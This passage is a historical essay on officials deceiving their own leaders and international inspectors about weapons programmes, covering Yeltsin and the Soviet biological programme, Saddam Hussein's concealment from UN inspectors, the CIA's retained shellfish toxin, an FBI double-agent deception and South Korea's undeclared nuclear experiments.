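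The Russian side then shifted the argument from the laboratories to the rules for visiting them. At a meeting in London in April 1994, the three governments discussed "Rules of the Road" for future visits, including a two-day limit per visit, a narrow definition of a site, and objectives agreed in advance by both sides. Russian negotiators wanted all of this settled before anyone saw a military laboratory, and said that the lack of rules had led the visitors to make false accusations. They also asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. By 1994 the defence ministry and arms industry officials were regularly reversing agreements made by the Russian foreign ministry's negotiators.

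In London the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their former programmes, and Russia gave nothing in return. In October 1994, in Moscow, Russia finally made a presentation about the Soviet programme, which Kelly says fell well short of what the other two had expected. The senior diplomats met again a year later but only added another dispute, over sites that had been active before 1975. In April 1996 Yevgeny Primakov, Kozyrev's successor as foreign minister, wrote to Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state. Christopher never replied, and the talks ended. The Russians had done most of the stalling, but by then the Americans had other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed.

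### How hard did Yeltsin try?

After the September statement, Yeltsin complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. Washington accepted this for years, and its treaty compliance reports up to 1995 said in effect that Yeltsin wanted to end the programme but could not get his officials to do it. This belief was convenient because the Americans and British wanted him to stay in power and had few other ways to influence Russia's generals.

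Yeltsin's officials certainly obstructed him. Biopreparat gave the foreign ministry nothing, the St Petersburg inquiry was weak, and NTI attributes much of the failure to the programme's compartmentation. But if Yeltsin was deceived, it can only have been about details such as which strains a laboratory still kept. He had told Baker that Moscow had lied, and two of the men responsible had told him directly that they wanted to continue. By the end of 1992 he had good reason to distrust their reports.

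Yeltsin's weakness is a better explanation, at least for the early period. In a cable of 30 January 1992, published by Savranskaya and Blanton, the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, judged that only the army could remove Yeltsin. A few days earlier, officers at an army conference of almost five thousand had accused Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the joint forces, of betraying the army, and he had to leave the room. In October 1993, the month of the Pokrov and Berdsk visits, Yeltsin needed the army's tanks to defeat a rebellious parliament. A president in that position might well avoid a confrontation with the army over germ laboratories.

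This does not explain his choice of people, though. Nobody is known to have forced him to put Kuntsevich in charge of the committee, and he could have added a few outsiders to it without much political damage. Yevstigneyev still had a senior post six years after Yeltsin promised to dismiss him.

The records of Yeltsin's meetings suggest that biological weapons did not interest him much. He could evidently master a technical brief when he cared about it. At Camp David in February 1992, he went through the details of missiles and warheads with President Bush so fluently that he asked, "Do I sound like an expert?" The White House's *Second Expanded Bilateral Session with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1994) records a very different response when President Bill Clinton raised biological weapons in the Kremlin on 14 January 1994. Clinton told him that American specialists believed illegal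 work was still going on and had given the Russian side a report about it. Yeltsin shook his head vigorously and pointed to his defence minister, Pavel Grachev, who shook his head too. Yeltsin said, "There is no illegal work."

Yeltsin was vouching for his country based on a gesture from the minister whose laboratories were under suspicion. Grachev then offered visits to any other facility, provided they were reciprocal, which was much more than Russian negotiators offered in London three months later. Near the end of the meeting, Yeltsin remarked that everything Clinton had said about biological and chemical weapons was true, which makes his earlier denial harder to interpret.

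In the same conversation, Yeltsin wrongly told Clinton that Russia had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. A few minutes later Grachev listed three tasks that Russia had to complete before it could ratify, and Russia later reported to the United Nations that its ratifying law was dated 5 November 1997. Yeltsin had no obvious reason to lie about something so easy to check, so he was probably mistaken. This shows how poorly he followed such matters, and it makes his denial about germ weapons weaker evidence either way.

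Leitenberg calls Yeltsin "inept and disinterested", and James Goodby, an American ambassador, compared him to the Wizard of Oz and said that he did not run his own government. By 1996 Yeltsin was telling Clinton not to bother him about the matter any more. No document shows him approving continued work, so there is little evidence that he secretly wanted the programme. Most likely he meant what he said in January 1992, found that carrying it out would require a long quarrel with the army, and did not care enough to have one. By January 1994 he was content to let the matter drop. His assurances from then on were careless at best, since he had been given a specific reason to check them and turned to Grachev instead.

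### What Moscow and Washington say now

Russia has since taken back much of what Yeltsin admitted. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials again said that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive and had broken no law. The government says that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work, and in 2020 it still listed Yeltsin's decree among its laws against making them. Before the convention's 2022 review conference, Russia proposed that the annual reports also cover military biological work that states do abroad, according to a statement on Embassy Life. This resembles the demand its negotiators made in the 1990s about American laboratories overseas.

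The United States has also hardened its position. In 2005 the State Department dropped the distinction between a willing president and his unwilling officials and reported that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme. Moscow replied that it strictly observed the convention, RFE/RL reported. The department's April 2025 compliance report again found that Russia has an offensive programme and is violating the convention. The three main military institutes were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, so outsiders could not check either government's account on site.

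## How far was Saddam Hussein misled about Iraq's weapons?

Saddam Hussein's officials lied to him constantly about his army and about new weapons that did not work. They are much less to blame for deceiving the United Nations about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, because Saddam had approved that himself. By the end of 2002, Iraq had long since destroyed nearly all its banned weapons and Saddam wanted the inspectors to confirm it, but he could not get a full account from his own government, and some of his ministers did not believe him.

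### The prisoners and the captured papers

After the invasion of March 2003, two American teams questioned the men who had run Iraq and read the papers they had left behind. Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, who headed US Joint Forces Command, wanted to know why the Iraqis had fought the war as they did. Kevin Woods led a small team that spent two years investigating this, and its results appeared in the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). The team could search almost 600,000 captured files, of which it used almost 700 and cited more than 100. In Baghdad in November 2003 it also interviewed prisoners and officers who were still free, usually for an hour or two with a map on the table. It did not interview Saddam, because American forces had not yet captured him.

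The Iraq Survey Group, with more than 1,200 specialists, searched for the banned weapons and reported in September 2004. Woods's team left that subject largely to the group. The group's interrogators questioned Saddam, and its analysts compared what prisoners said with documents and with what other people said about them. They had few high-level papers. Saddam gave his important orders aloud, and an order from the 1980s told staff to write top-secret instructions by hand so that no typist would see them. The group found no government policy files on security, and ashes in Iraqi offices suggested that officials had burned them.

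Both investigations therefore relied heavily on men in custody, who had reasons to distort the truth. Some wanted favours from the Americans and others wanted to hide their own crimes. Ali Hassan al-Majid, whom the press called "Chemical Ali" because he had used gas on Kurdish civilians in 1987, had an impressive memory except about his own actions, and interrogators considered him a con man. Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard corps commander, talked to Woods's team for more than 20 hours over five interviews. The team thought him truthful, but most of his stories portray him as brave. Woods's team generally accepted the interrogators' opinion of who was honest and did not try to form its own.

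The claim that everyone lied to Saddam also suited nearly everyone who made it. Generals could use it to explain a defeat, and ministers to explain why they had gone along with him. They tended to blame the lying on others. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, blamed the weapons industry, the head of the weapons industry blamed university professors, and several people blamed Saddam's personal secretary, who told interrogators that Saddam had not understood how weak the army was. The general picture is still believable, because captured letters and recordings contain the same kind of flattery and false reporting that the prisoners described, but the individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

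### Good news about the army

Saddam had made it dangerous to be honest with him. In 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly, he asked his ministers for candid advice. Riyadh al-Ani, the health minister, suggested that he step down until there was peace and then return. Saddam had him killed and his body delivered to his wife in pieces. Both American investigations got this story from Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, a relative of al-Ani's, who later ran Iraq's weapons industry. Officers also knew of a brigadier general who had spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraq's. When an interrogator asked al-Majid how Saddam treated people who brought him bad news, al-Majid said he didn't know, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he had never seen anyone do so.

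At a military conference on 23 December 1995, Hamdani told Saddam and most of the senior commanders that the gap between Iraqi and American forces was growing, and that Iraq should replace its heavy armoured units with light infantry and prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam replied that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead. Other speakers who had planned to say similar things hastily rewrote their talks. The air force had prepared a report concluding that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of spare parts and training, but about two days later it told Saddam that its strength would increase by then.

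The lies often passed through people close to Saddam. In December 2002 several Republican Guard commanders decided to tell him the truth about their forces, but his secretary met them first and told them to make him happy, so they lied again. According to a former official, Saddam heard at the end of 2000 that about seventy military vehicles would not move, and he told his son Qusay to deal with it. Mechanics took the money for repairs and presented seventy clean, freshly painted vehicles, but when an inspector asked for drivers to move them across the yard, none would start. Qusay had already told his father that the vehicles were working, so he ordered his staff not to tell Saddam otherwise.

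Local officials could report wildly wrong numbers. In late March 2003 a retired commander of the navy, whom the defence minister had appointed to advise on a land campaign, asked party leaders in the southern town of Samawa how many fighters they had. Their figures added up to 120,000 before the American bombing began, and they said 30,000 loyal men remained. He toured the positions and found fewer than 3,000. Reports from places like this went up to Baghdad. On 30 March Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal, because it was winning. American tanks were then about a hundred miles south of the capital, refuelling for the final advance.

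Saddam sometimes heard the truth. In September 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, Nizar al-Khazraji, the army chief of staff, told him that war with the United States was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. Saddam ended the meeting before Khazraji finished and later dismissed him. In 1994 some division commanders warned him that they could not fight the Americans if he invaded Kuwait again, and he told them to think of war as a spiritual battle. He had also forbidden his intelligence services to analyse American politics because he considered this his own speciality. So the people around him reinforced mistaken beliefs that he had protected for years.

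Saddam also knew that his subordinates lied. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he used to check their reports by visiting units and asking pointed questions, but did this much less by 1998, as he became more reclusive. He feared assassination, apparently more so after gunmen badly wounded his son Uday in December 1996. He said that he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, in case the Americans located him. Taha Yassin Ramadan, one of his vice presidents, sometimes needed three days to reach him.

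Despite all the false reports, Saddam judged some things correctly. He kept the air force out of the war in 2003 because he thought its aircraft were worse than useless against the Americans, so he had not believed the optimistic forecast of 1995 for long. His worst mistake was to think that the United States would not send an army to Baghdad. This was mainly a misjudgment of American politics, on which he took little advice.

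### Weapons that did not work

The weapons industry also lied to Saddam. The Military Industrialization Commission, the state body that ran it, listed more than 170 research projects, worth over 320 million dinars in total, in its annual report for 2002–2003. One senior official told American investigators that when Saddam ordered weapons the commission's leaders knew they could not build, they assured him it would be easy and later showed him faked plans. Aziz said they had promised Saddam special weapons to get money and cars from him, and asked why none of the weapons had worked.

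Huwaysh, the minister in charge of the commission from 1997, complained about people who bypassed him. Inventors and badly paid professors could take an idea straight to Saddam, who might reward them with a new car and order the commission to fund the project. In January 2000 a retired defence scientist won Saddam's support for a drone that Huwaysh opposed, and the project never got beyond two prototypes. In late 2002 Saddam ordered the commission to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a computer virus.

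The evidence that scientists fooled Saddam into thinking he had chemical or nuclear weapons is weak. The projects that witnesses describe in any detail are things like the drone, the satellite virus and some patrol boats that the navy never received, and Aziz did not explain what he meant by special weapons. A false claim about a drone shows that the industry was corrupt, but it is poor evidence that anyone was reporting stocks of anthrax that did not exist.

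The records on banned weapons suggest that Saddam was unsure whether Iraq had a secret weapons programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), drawing on captured records and the private archives of Iraqi scientists and officials, describes scientists proposing new weapons programmes after the inspectors left in 1998, and officials refusing because the work would break UN resolutions. Saddam and other leaders also kept asking their staff to confirm that Iraq had no active programmes. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they were worried about what their scientists might be doing. They may instead have been hoping for a different answer, since many of Saddam's advisers believed he would have restarted the work once the UN lifted its sanctions.

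### The secret destruction of 1991

Iraq's deception of the UN began at the top of the regime. In April 1991, the Security Council set its disarmament terms in resolution 687. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, then met the senior weapons scientists to decide what Iraq should declare. They advised him to admit everything, because nobody could hide the programmes' thousands of employees and large buildings. Kamel chose to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew, so Iraq admitted to the missiles and most of the chemical weapons, which it had used against Iran, and hid the nuclear and biological programmes. Iraqi intelligence officers wrote memos protesting that they could not keep up the cover stories for long.

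In the summer of 1991 David Kay, an American inspector, and his team came across a convoy of 85 trucks taking nuclear equipment away from a site they were visiting, and photographed it. Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, went to Baghdad and offered the government a way out, suggesting that perhaps it had misunderstood what the UN resolution required. Iraqi officials insisted that they had no nuclear weapons programme, but within days they gave in. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, while Blix's agency dealt with the nuclear one. According to UNSCOM's *Iraq Concealment*, Iraq later disclosed that it had formed a special committee under Tariq Aziz on 30 June 1991, and that the committee decided to declare the nuclear programme on 7 July.

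UNSCOM understood that the same committee also decided to secretly destroy much of what Iraq was still hiding, without the inspectors present. In July 1991 Iraqi teams burned, blew up or buried thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones. Several officials later said, independently, that they had feared the Americans would attack and the government might fall if Iraq admitted to still more weapons. The decision was disastrous for them because the inspectors' method was to account for every warhead and rocket, which they could not do for weapons destroyed without witnesses.

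Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war, Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons "entirely unrecorded" because it had not foreseen having to prove it. This explanation is hard to accept, since the resolution had required international supervision three months before the destruction. More likely, the men who hid the weapons did not want to leave evidence of them.

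The Iraqi teams had not destroyed everything they were supposed to. UNSCOM found that someone had hidden machine tools for making banned missiles, and that at least three missiles survived that summer. After 1992 Iraqi officials planted, moved and removed wreckage at some of the destruction sites. The inspectors excavated the sites, interviewed people who had taken part and studied aerial photographs, and found some evidence that supported Iraq's account and some that did not. In July 1998 Iraq admitted that it had misled them for the previous two years about the destruction of missile engine parts.

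By then, even the people who had ordered the weapons destroyed would have found it difficult to write a true history of the destruction. Iraq's security services had carried out much of the work, and the leadership refused to let any declaration mention them. The services had also tested biological weapons on political prisoners. When senior officials discussed among themselves what to disclose, they often mentioned the Nuremberg trials.

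### Hussein Kamel changes sides

Early in 1995 UN inspectors showed the Iraqis strong evidence of the biological programme, and the leadership argued about how to respond. Aziz wanted to admit it because Iraq had already admitted everything else. Kamel said this would mean sanctions for ever. For four years Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its declarations about the chemical ones, so admitting to them would make the inspectors reopen all the files. The two sides settled on an absurd compromise, and in July 1995 Iraq declared that it had produced large quantities of biological agents but had never put them into weapons.

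Kamel was probably right about how the inspectors would react, but he had created the problem. His role also makes it harder to say how much Saddam knew. Officials obeyed Kamel because they assumed he spoke for Saddam, and he could largely do what he liked. Saddam could therefore have approved the general policy of concealment without learning which papers Kamel was keeping or where.

In August 1995, after quarrelling with Saddam's family over corruption and other matters, Kamel fled to Jordan with some of the hidden documents. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they tried to pre-empt him by handing over decades' worth of papers they had been hiding. Inspectors collected the papers from a farm called Haider. According to the Iraq Inquiry, aerial photographs showed someone removing several shipping containers from the farm shortly beforehand, and the papers had clear gaps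 on production methods and the military's role. Sceptical members of the Security Council treated the handover as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

Even the officials in charge were unsure of the facts. On 14 August 1995 Husam Amin, who directed the office that dealt with the inspectors, wrote a report on what Kamel might disclose. He said that Iraq had made kilograms of enriched uranium and declared only grams, but it had declared about 1.2 kilograms. Mahdi Obeidi, a scientist in the nuclear programme, thought that Amin was unfamiliar with nuclear matters. This seems likely, and it means that the man responsible for Iraq's declarations mistook a true declaration for a false one.

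After Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, the Special Security Organization, the agency closest to Saddam, issued an order that anyone who obeyed Kamel's instructions would face execution. Until the previous summer, officials had risked punishment for disobeying him.

### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had strong reasons to confess by the mid-1990s. The sanctions were ruining the country, and Aziz had warned his colleagues as early as late 1991 that its institutions were collapsing. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) explains why Iraq did not simply confess. If the leaders kept denying things, the Security Council would keep the sanctions in place, but new admissions would prove their earlier declarations false and make the Council even less willing to lift them. The resolution did not end the sanctions automatically once Iraq complied, so the Iraqis could confess everything and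 still get nothing for it.

Small items could be as awkward to disclose as whole programmes. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (Milan, 2020) quotes the historian Gudrun Harrer on a filament-winding machine that the inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If the Iraqis had mentioned it, the inspectors would have asked what else was missing. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Harrer cites, recalled that "One cover-up led to another, and another".

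Foreign governments made the dilemma worse. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, which was reasonable so soon after the convoy. In 1992 UN inspectors privately told Washington and London that Iraq's banned weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting, but Braut-Hegghammer found that the American view hardly changed. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said in effect that the United States would keep the sanctions whatever Iraq did. The Iraqi leadership then lost its main reason to cooperate, and at the end of 1998 the inspectors left.

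Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq's leaders had a severe principal–agent problem, meaning that they could not get honest work and reports from subordinates who knew more than they did and had different aims. Some officials kept documents that the inspectors were looking for, including designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and hid them in their gardens. Some hoped to sell them, and others were waiting for the government to fall. Saddam gained nothing from this concealment and may well not have known about it, but the inspectors had no good way to distinguish it from concealment he had ordered.

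### Generals who expected to find the weapons

Saddam's secrecy also misled people in his own government. According to al-Majid, members of the Revolutionary Command Council, the highest body in the state, asked Saddam before the war whether Iraq had banned weapons. He said it did not. Someone suggested that the government remove any doubt, but Saddam refused because Israel might attack if it knew that Iraq had none. Al-Majid said he believed Saddam, but that others in the ruling circle still thought the weapons existed.

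Saddam's ministers had good reason to be confused, because they had heard him deny having weapons in public while hiding them, and now he was denying it again in private and refusing to prove it. For months after the invasion, several senior officials told American interviewers that there might still be weapons somewhere, though they insisted they had no direct knowledge of any. They reasoned that Iraq had used such weapons before and might need them against Iran, and that in such a secretive government another unit could easily have had them without telling anyone. At least one was persuaded partly by how sure the Western governments seemed, particularly when they quoted the CIA.

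When the UN sent inspectors back in late 2002, Saddam decided to cooperate so as not to give President George W. Bush an excuse for war. Ramadan, who chaired the committee responsible, was unsure what he was allowed to offer the inspectors and sometimes could not reach Saddam to ask. Factory managers were still blocking inspectors because they thought Saddam wanted them to. Staff at the Military Industrialization Commission did not believe the new policy. They had learned over many years to withhold information, and they feared being punished for obeying the order. According to Huwaysh, Ramadan had to speak to a mass meeting of them for three hours in early 2003 to persuade them that the order was real. Amin also spent hours pleading with his staff, and only some of them did as he asked.

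Iraqi officials could look guilty even when they were cooperating properly. One Republican Guard commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from the wireless instructions, because the leadership wanted nothing left that an inspector might call a violation. American intelligence intercepted the conversation, and on 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented it to the Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding such weapons. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis concluded that the order was probably an attempt to comply. It also published an Iraqi intelligence memo of 15 December 2002 that is harder to reconcile with compliance. In the memo, an escort reported that Russian and Turkish scientists had hidden from the inspectors during a visit, and asked for guidance.

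### Bluff, bodyguards or fear of confessing?

Al-Majid's story about Israel supports the view that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he still had the weapons. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis largely accepted this view, describing Saddam as trying to persuade the West that the weapons were gone and his neighbours that they were not. Saddam himself gave it some support. In a June 2000 speech he said that Iraq could not give up strategic weapons if its neighbours kept theirs, and he later told his interrogator that he had meant the speech to influence Iran and the UN. UN inspectors had suggested in 1992 that Iraq wanted to hide its weakness from Iran.

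The idea that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran explains well why he would not make a dramatic public confession, but it explains the details much less well. Frightening Iran did not require lying about the destruction of missile engine parts, and officials would hardly have hidden papers in their gardens for that purpose. Braut-Hegghammer found a useful test in records from early 2002, when Iraq considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Scientists, intelligence agencies and other officials wrote down their objections. They worried about breaking non-proliferation treaties by spreading technical information, exposing Iraq's former suppliers and revealing details of its missiles. None of them objected that Iraq had active programmes to protect, and security was a minor theme that came up only over the missiles. If deterring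 Iran had been the main purpose, somebody should probably have raised it, although officials who did not know about a bluff could not have done so.

Other writers argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to protect Saddam himself. The organisations that guarded him had also hidden weapons and documents, so inspectors investigating the concealment had to look into his bodyguards and sometimes asked to enter his palaces. Saddam had reason to fear that the inspectors would help somebody kill him. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that Washington had used the UN team to plant spying devices in Iraq, and by then the United States had spent years trying to organise a coup.

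Saddam's wish to protect his residences and security services accounts well for the confrontations of 1996 to 1998, and Braut-Hegghammer accepts that it should surprise nobody. It does not explain why Kamel hid the nuclear programme in 1991, before the inspectors had arrived, or why Aziz and Kamel argued in 1995 about sanctions and the accounting. Fear of confessing explains both better. The two motives also reinforced each other, because officials could not honestly describe the destruction of 1991 without naming the security services, which Saddam had other reasons to keep hidden.

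The documents suggest that Saddam started a deception, lost track of some of it, and was sometimes content to leave people guessing. The theory that he was bluffing about having weapons, which would mean he directed the whole deception, is weak.

### What Saddam knew

Saddam knew in 1991 that Iraq was cheating, and there is no sign that Kamel or anyone else tricked him into the main lie. The Iraq Survey Group says he endorsed the policy of deceiving the inspectors. After his capture, he admitted that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When interrogators asked whether failing to disclose everything had also been a mistake, he called it a very good question but did not answer.

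Saddam probably knew far less about the details. He relied on Kamel for information about the early years, on security officers for the destruction, and on Amin's office for the paperwork, and after 1998 he had largely stopped checking what anyone told him. The declaration Iraq submitted in December 2002 ran to thousands of pages and truthfully denied any active programme, but its compilers left out some historical facts that Iraq had declared before, because they feared the Americans would use them to justify an invasion.

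Some of Iraq's old weapons also remained. Between 2004 and 2011 the United States recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s. They were useless as an arsenal and were not the stockpile that Washington had gone to war over. There is no evidence that Saddam knew about most of them, and because the 1991 records were missing, nobody in Baghdad could have told him.

Inspections might have settled most of the remaining questions if they had continued beyond March 2003, when the invasion began. Early that year Amer al-Saadi, the scientific adviser who spoke for Iraq in public, proposed several ways to verify Iraq's destruction of weapons in 1991. Blix, who now led the UN inspectors, thought these methods could have worked within months, though they could never have accounted for every weapon.

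## Has this happened under elected governments?

At least four cases under elected governments are well documented, two American, one South Korean and one South African, not counting false certifications about surveillance and laboratories. Officials have kept poisons that their president had ordered them to destroy, told a rival state the opposite of their government's policy, or left experiments out of reports to inspectors. Officials in an elected government rarely risk more than their careers by telling a leader something unwelcome, whereas Saddam Hussein's officials risked their lives. A judge, a legislator or a journalist may also find out what officials in an elected government are hiding.

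### The CIA's shellfish toxin

On 14 February 1970 President Richard Nixon extended his renunciation of biological weapons, announced the previous November, to toxins, which are poisons that living things make. He told the government to destroy all its stocks except what it needed for defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention did not yet exist, and his diplomats used the decision to persuade other governments to agree to it.

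The CIA had a stock of such poisons at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, where it had been paying for work since 1952. Only two or three of its officers had access at a time. Most of the evidence about the stock is in the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of hearings that Senator Frank Church's committee held in September 1975. The Army destroyed most of the CIA's poisons in 1970. But Nathan Gordon, who then ran the agency's chemistry branch, testified that somebody at Fort Detrick had phoned to offer him its shellfish toxin, which attacks the nervous system and kills quickly. Gordon accepted, and the toxin went into a storeroom in Washington.

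In 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of the toxin there, along with 8 milligrams of cobra venom. A CIA official told the committee that the toxin could kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed, and many more if fired from the agency's dart guns. The Army had received permission to keep 3 grams for research. Gordon thought a laboratory might reasonably need 2 to 4 grams, and nobody had done any research with the CIA's supply. By one senator's reading of the labels, more than half of it had come from the Public Health Service, and Gordon could not explain how it had reached Fort Detrick.

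Gordon kept the toxin because it was very hard to extract and the CIA might need it one day. He said he had read about Nixon's decision only in press releases and had concluded that it applied to military programmes and that shellfish toxin was arguably a chemical weapon. A National Security Council memorandum of 20 February 1970 would have shown him that he was wrong on the second point, because it covered toxins however they were made. The memorandum went to Richard Helms, the director of the CIA. Nixon had announced the policy publicly, but the memorandum was secret, and Helms thought that it had therefore probably gone no further than his deputy for operations, Thomas Karamessines.

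Helms and Karamessines testified that they had agreed to obey Nixon, and that Karamessines had passed the order orally to Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the technical division. According to Karamessines, Gottlieb reported that it was done. Gordon said that he never received such an order and would have obeyed one. Neither the CIA nor the committee could find a written order. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that the committee had subpoenaed Gottlieb, the only man who could say whether he had passed the order on, and that Gottlieb had warned he might refuse to answer.

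Gordon's story has weaknesses. On 16 February 1970 he dictated a draft memo from Karamessines to Helms, noting that the CIA's poisons were not on the Army's inventory and offering to move them to a private laboratory if Helms wanted to keep them. Helms and Karamessines said they never saw it. So Gordon, or someone near him, thought that keeping the poisons needed the director's approval, yet Gordon kept the toxin without it. William Colby, the director in 1975, testified that the former branch chief, evidently Gordon, remembered his superior telling him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. He passed the message on but left out the toxin, which was already in Washington. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Gordon received no order.

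There is no sign that Nixon knew. Helms had not told the officials who studied germ weapons for Nixon that the CIA had any, and did not remember telling Nixon or Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. Helms thought Nixon might have heard of the work during his eight years as vice president. Nixon may therefore have renounced these weapons without knowing which parts of his government held them. Gordon testified that he would have included the CIA's stockpile on a list if Helms had asked for one, but nobody asked.

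Church opened the hearings by saying that the CIA had held the poisons for five years after the United States had made an international commitment not to. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, corrected him. The convention had bound the United States only since late March 1975, about eight weeks before the CIA found the toxin on 20 May, and it gave members nine months to destroy their stocks. The CIA had therefore disobeyed a president for five years but had hardly had time to break the treaty. Without the search, though, the United States would have breached a convention it had sponsored while its president still believed it was complying. Leonard applied the lesson to treaties that nobody can verify, saying that "we could not know about our own situation", let alone another government's.

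The toxin was discovered because Colby had repeatedly told his staff to report questionable activities from the past. A first search in 1973 had missed it. In late April 1975 an officer who had not been directly involved mentioned the work at Fort Detrick, and the agency searched its storerooms. Colby told the White House and the heads of the four congressional committees that oversaw the CIA, and in mid-June he told Church's committee.

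Leonard suggested that in future a written order should go down the chain of command, with each official signing a certificate that he had read it and that, to the best of his knowledge, his office was complying. He had heard that the Army had done something similar for the treaty on anti-missile defences. The idea might have worked on Gordon, who would have had to destroy the toxin, report it or sign a false certificate.

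### The FBI's imaginary germ programme

While Gordon was hiding the poison, the FBI and the US Army were using their double agent to tell Soviet intelligence about a stock that did not exist. According to Leitenberg, they had been giving it false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965 to mislead Soviet scientists, and continued after Nixon closed the programme.

The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, after the FBI briefed a group at the State Department and someone there saw the problem and alerted the council. The White House committee that approved covert operations had no authority over some FBI operations, so no one whose job was to protect Nixon's policy had been watching. The operation ended by the middle of the year, before any government had signed the convention. It is unclear whether the agent told Moscow that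 the programme was over or just stopped mentioning it. If he just stopped mentioning it, the Soviets had no reason to think it had ended.

In this case the leader's public statement was true, apart from Gordon's 11 grams, but his own officials were making it look false. The FBI seems to have thought it was still useful to deceive an enemy about weapons after the president had decided it was better for the enemy to believe him.

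The messages ended a few months before the Soviet leadership approved its great expansion of the germ programme. The Central Committee papers never mention them, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992 and would not necessarily refer to a spy's reports from 1970. Leitenberg's interviews with Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists are better evidence that the deception made no difference. Soviet intelligence also never identified a place in the United States where such work might be going on. The expansion would probably have happened anyway, though an official who wanted it would have found the messages useful.

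No court, committee of Congress or newspaper had any part in stopping the operation.

### South Korea's experiments

In 2004 South Korea admitted to a series of nuclear experiments that it had hidden from the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it had been obliged to report all its nuclear material since 1975. A stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, came into force that February and required the government to give the agency a much fuller declaration. The government did so on 23 August, revealing that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It said it had discovered this only in June 2004.

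Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb makers usually want about 90 per cent. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced enriched material that averaged 10 per cent and reached 77 per cent. They made only 200 milligrams, far too little for a weapon. But the metal came from a batch of about 154 kilograms that the institute had made in the 1980s and never reported, and the August declaration did not cover all of that work either. Inspectors discovered some of it themselves.

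In 1981 scientists in Seoul also put a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium into a research reactor for 82 days. In April and May 1982 they dissolved it to study how to separate the plutonium that had formed in it. South Korea estimated that the solution contained less than 40 milligrams of plutonium. A third set of experiments, from 1979 to 1981, tried to enrich uranium chemically and barely succeeded. The government declared the chemical enrichment experiments in October 2004, after inspectors found published information and asked about it.

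The authorities said the scientists had done the laser and plutonium work without the government's knowledge or permission. The claim is fairly believable for the laser experiments, at least if "the government" means ministers. The quantities were tiny, the institute had dismantled the equipment, and the government reported the experiments itself, in the first declaration that would have required it to question the institute closely. It told the IAEA that only the institute's president had authorised them.

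But the institute was a government body, about 14 of its scientists took part, and the inspectors counted at least ten related experiments with uranium between 1993 and 2000. The IAEA also asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 South Korea let the inspectors in but would not let them take samples. It continued to assure them that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The officials who gave this assurance may have been repeating what the institute told them, but after two requests for a visit they had good reason to check it.

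The claim that the government did not know is much weaker for the plutonium. At the end of May 1982 South Korea reported that the fuel assembly was still inside the reactor, although the scientists had already dissolved it. In September 1983 it reported the assembly as discarded and unirradiated, which plainly contradicted what it had earlier told the IAEA about the irradiation. In 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the site, and in December 1999 they began to ask about them. South Korea gave no explanation until March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the first. The government of 1999 may well have known nothing about an experiment from 1982, when the country was under military rule, but it had more than four years to find out after the inspectors began asking.

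The South Korean public also had reason to care. Arms Control Today pointed out that in 1991 the country had signed a joint declaration with North Korea in which both renounced facilities for enriching uranium and reprocessing nuclear fuel. A few laser experiments may not amount to a facility, but they made it easy for the North to accuse the South of breaking the declaration.

The IAEA called South Korea's failures to report the experiments "a matter of serious concern", though the amounts of nuclear material were not significant and nothing suggested that the experiments had continued. South Korea corrected its records, and the inspectors sealed the main equipment. On 26 November 2004 the agency's board endorsed the concern in a published statement (IAEA, 2004) and closed its discussion without referring the case to the Security Council.

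### Project Coast

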